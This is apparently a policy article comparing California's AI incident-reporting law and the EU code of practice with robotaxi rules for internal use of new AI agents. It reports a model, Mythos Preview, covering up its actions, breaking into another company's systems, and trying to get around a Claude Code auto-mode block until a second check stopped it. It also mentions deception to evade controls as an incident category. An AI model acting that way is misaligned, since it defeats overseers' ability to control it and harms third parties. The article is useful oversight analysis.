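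Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule also applies to internal use, but few incidents will qualify. The term covers catastrophic harm, and injuries or deaths caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. Mythos Preview's leak and the stopped evaluations almost certainly don't qualify. Its cover-ups come closer to qualifying, but Anthropic judged the overall risk from the model to be very low. Breaking into another company's systems does not qualify by itself. From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries of incident reports without naming the companies, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial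 intelligence models*.

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, explicitly counts a developer's own use of a model as use. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when more people get access or the model gets new tools.

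The full assessment can wait until the company puts the model on the market. For that assessment, the code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, compared with Anthropic's 24 hours. Similarly, a company has to finish a new assessment before it gives customers a version with significant new tools, but if only its staff get the tools, it may finish the assessment within a "reasonable" time afterwards.

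The code has stricter incident reporting rules than California. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of breach the code is meant to cover.

| | Robotaxi with employee passengers in California | New agent used by a laboratory's staff |
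|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk without having agreed | Other road users | Colleagues, and anyone whose data or systems the agent can reach |
| What the company must report | Crashes, and events such as hard braking and cars getting stuck | In California, risk summaries and critical safety incidents; under the EU code, serious incidents |
| What needs outside approval | Driving without a specialist, and later changes such as a new area or type of road | Nothing under either set of rules |

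A robotaxi company in California needs a permit before its own employees can ride without a specialist, but an AI laboratory needs no outside approval to give its staff a new agent with access to all its code.

### How much to check before staff start

The case for early internal use is that it found faults the review had missed. Anthropic saw the worst behaviour before it offered the model to more outsiders. It then changed the training and found no clear cover-ups in the final version. If staff had waited for better tests, customers might have discovered these faults first, with less monitoring and no engineer nearby.

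The case for checking first is that some harm, such as a break-in at another company, is immediate and can't be undone. Anthropic also had earlier warnings from its monitoring of training, which had shown milder forms of the same behaviour, though the company couldn't tell how they would carry over to real work. Axios reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

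These arguments conflict mainly when staff get an agent with all its permissions at once. A laboratory could instead add permissions in steps, much as GitHub recommends for write access, and read the sessions before each step. This would slow the staff down, and some faults would still appear only when the agent used real tools, but an early mistake would do much less damage.

Anthropic moved partly in this direction during 2026. It reports that its computing clusters now block outgoing connections by default and that fewer people and programs have permanent access to model weights or customer data. It also extended monitoring to most internal use of agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such limits don't depend on the model behaving well. For instance, when Claude Code's auto mode blocked an early version of Mythos Preview,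 the model tried to get around the block and a second automatic check stopped it.

Anthropic plans to repeat the review before staff use future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools staff use. A fixed 24-hour limit would still be a weakness. Quartz reported that Waymo gave no date for public rides when it announced employee rides in Denver and three other cities, so Waymo could take longer if problems appeared. A laboratory could similarly require a set number of long, closely monitored sessions before it gives an agent wider access, however many days they take.
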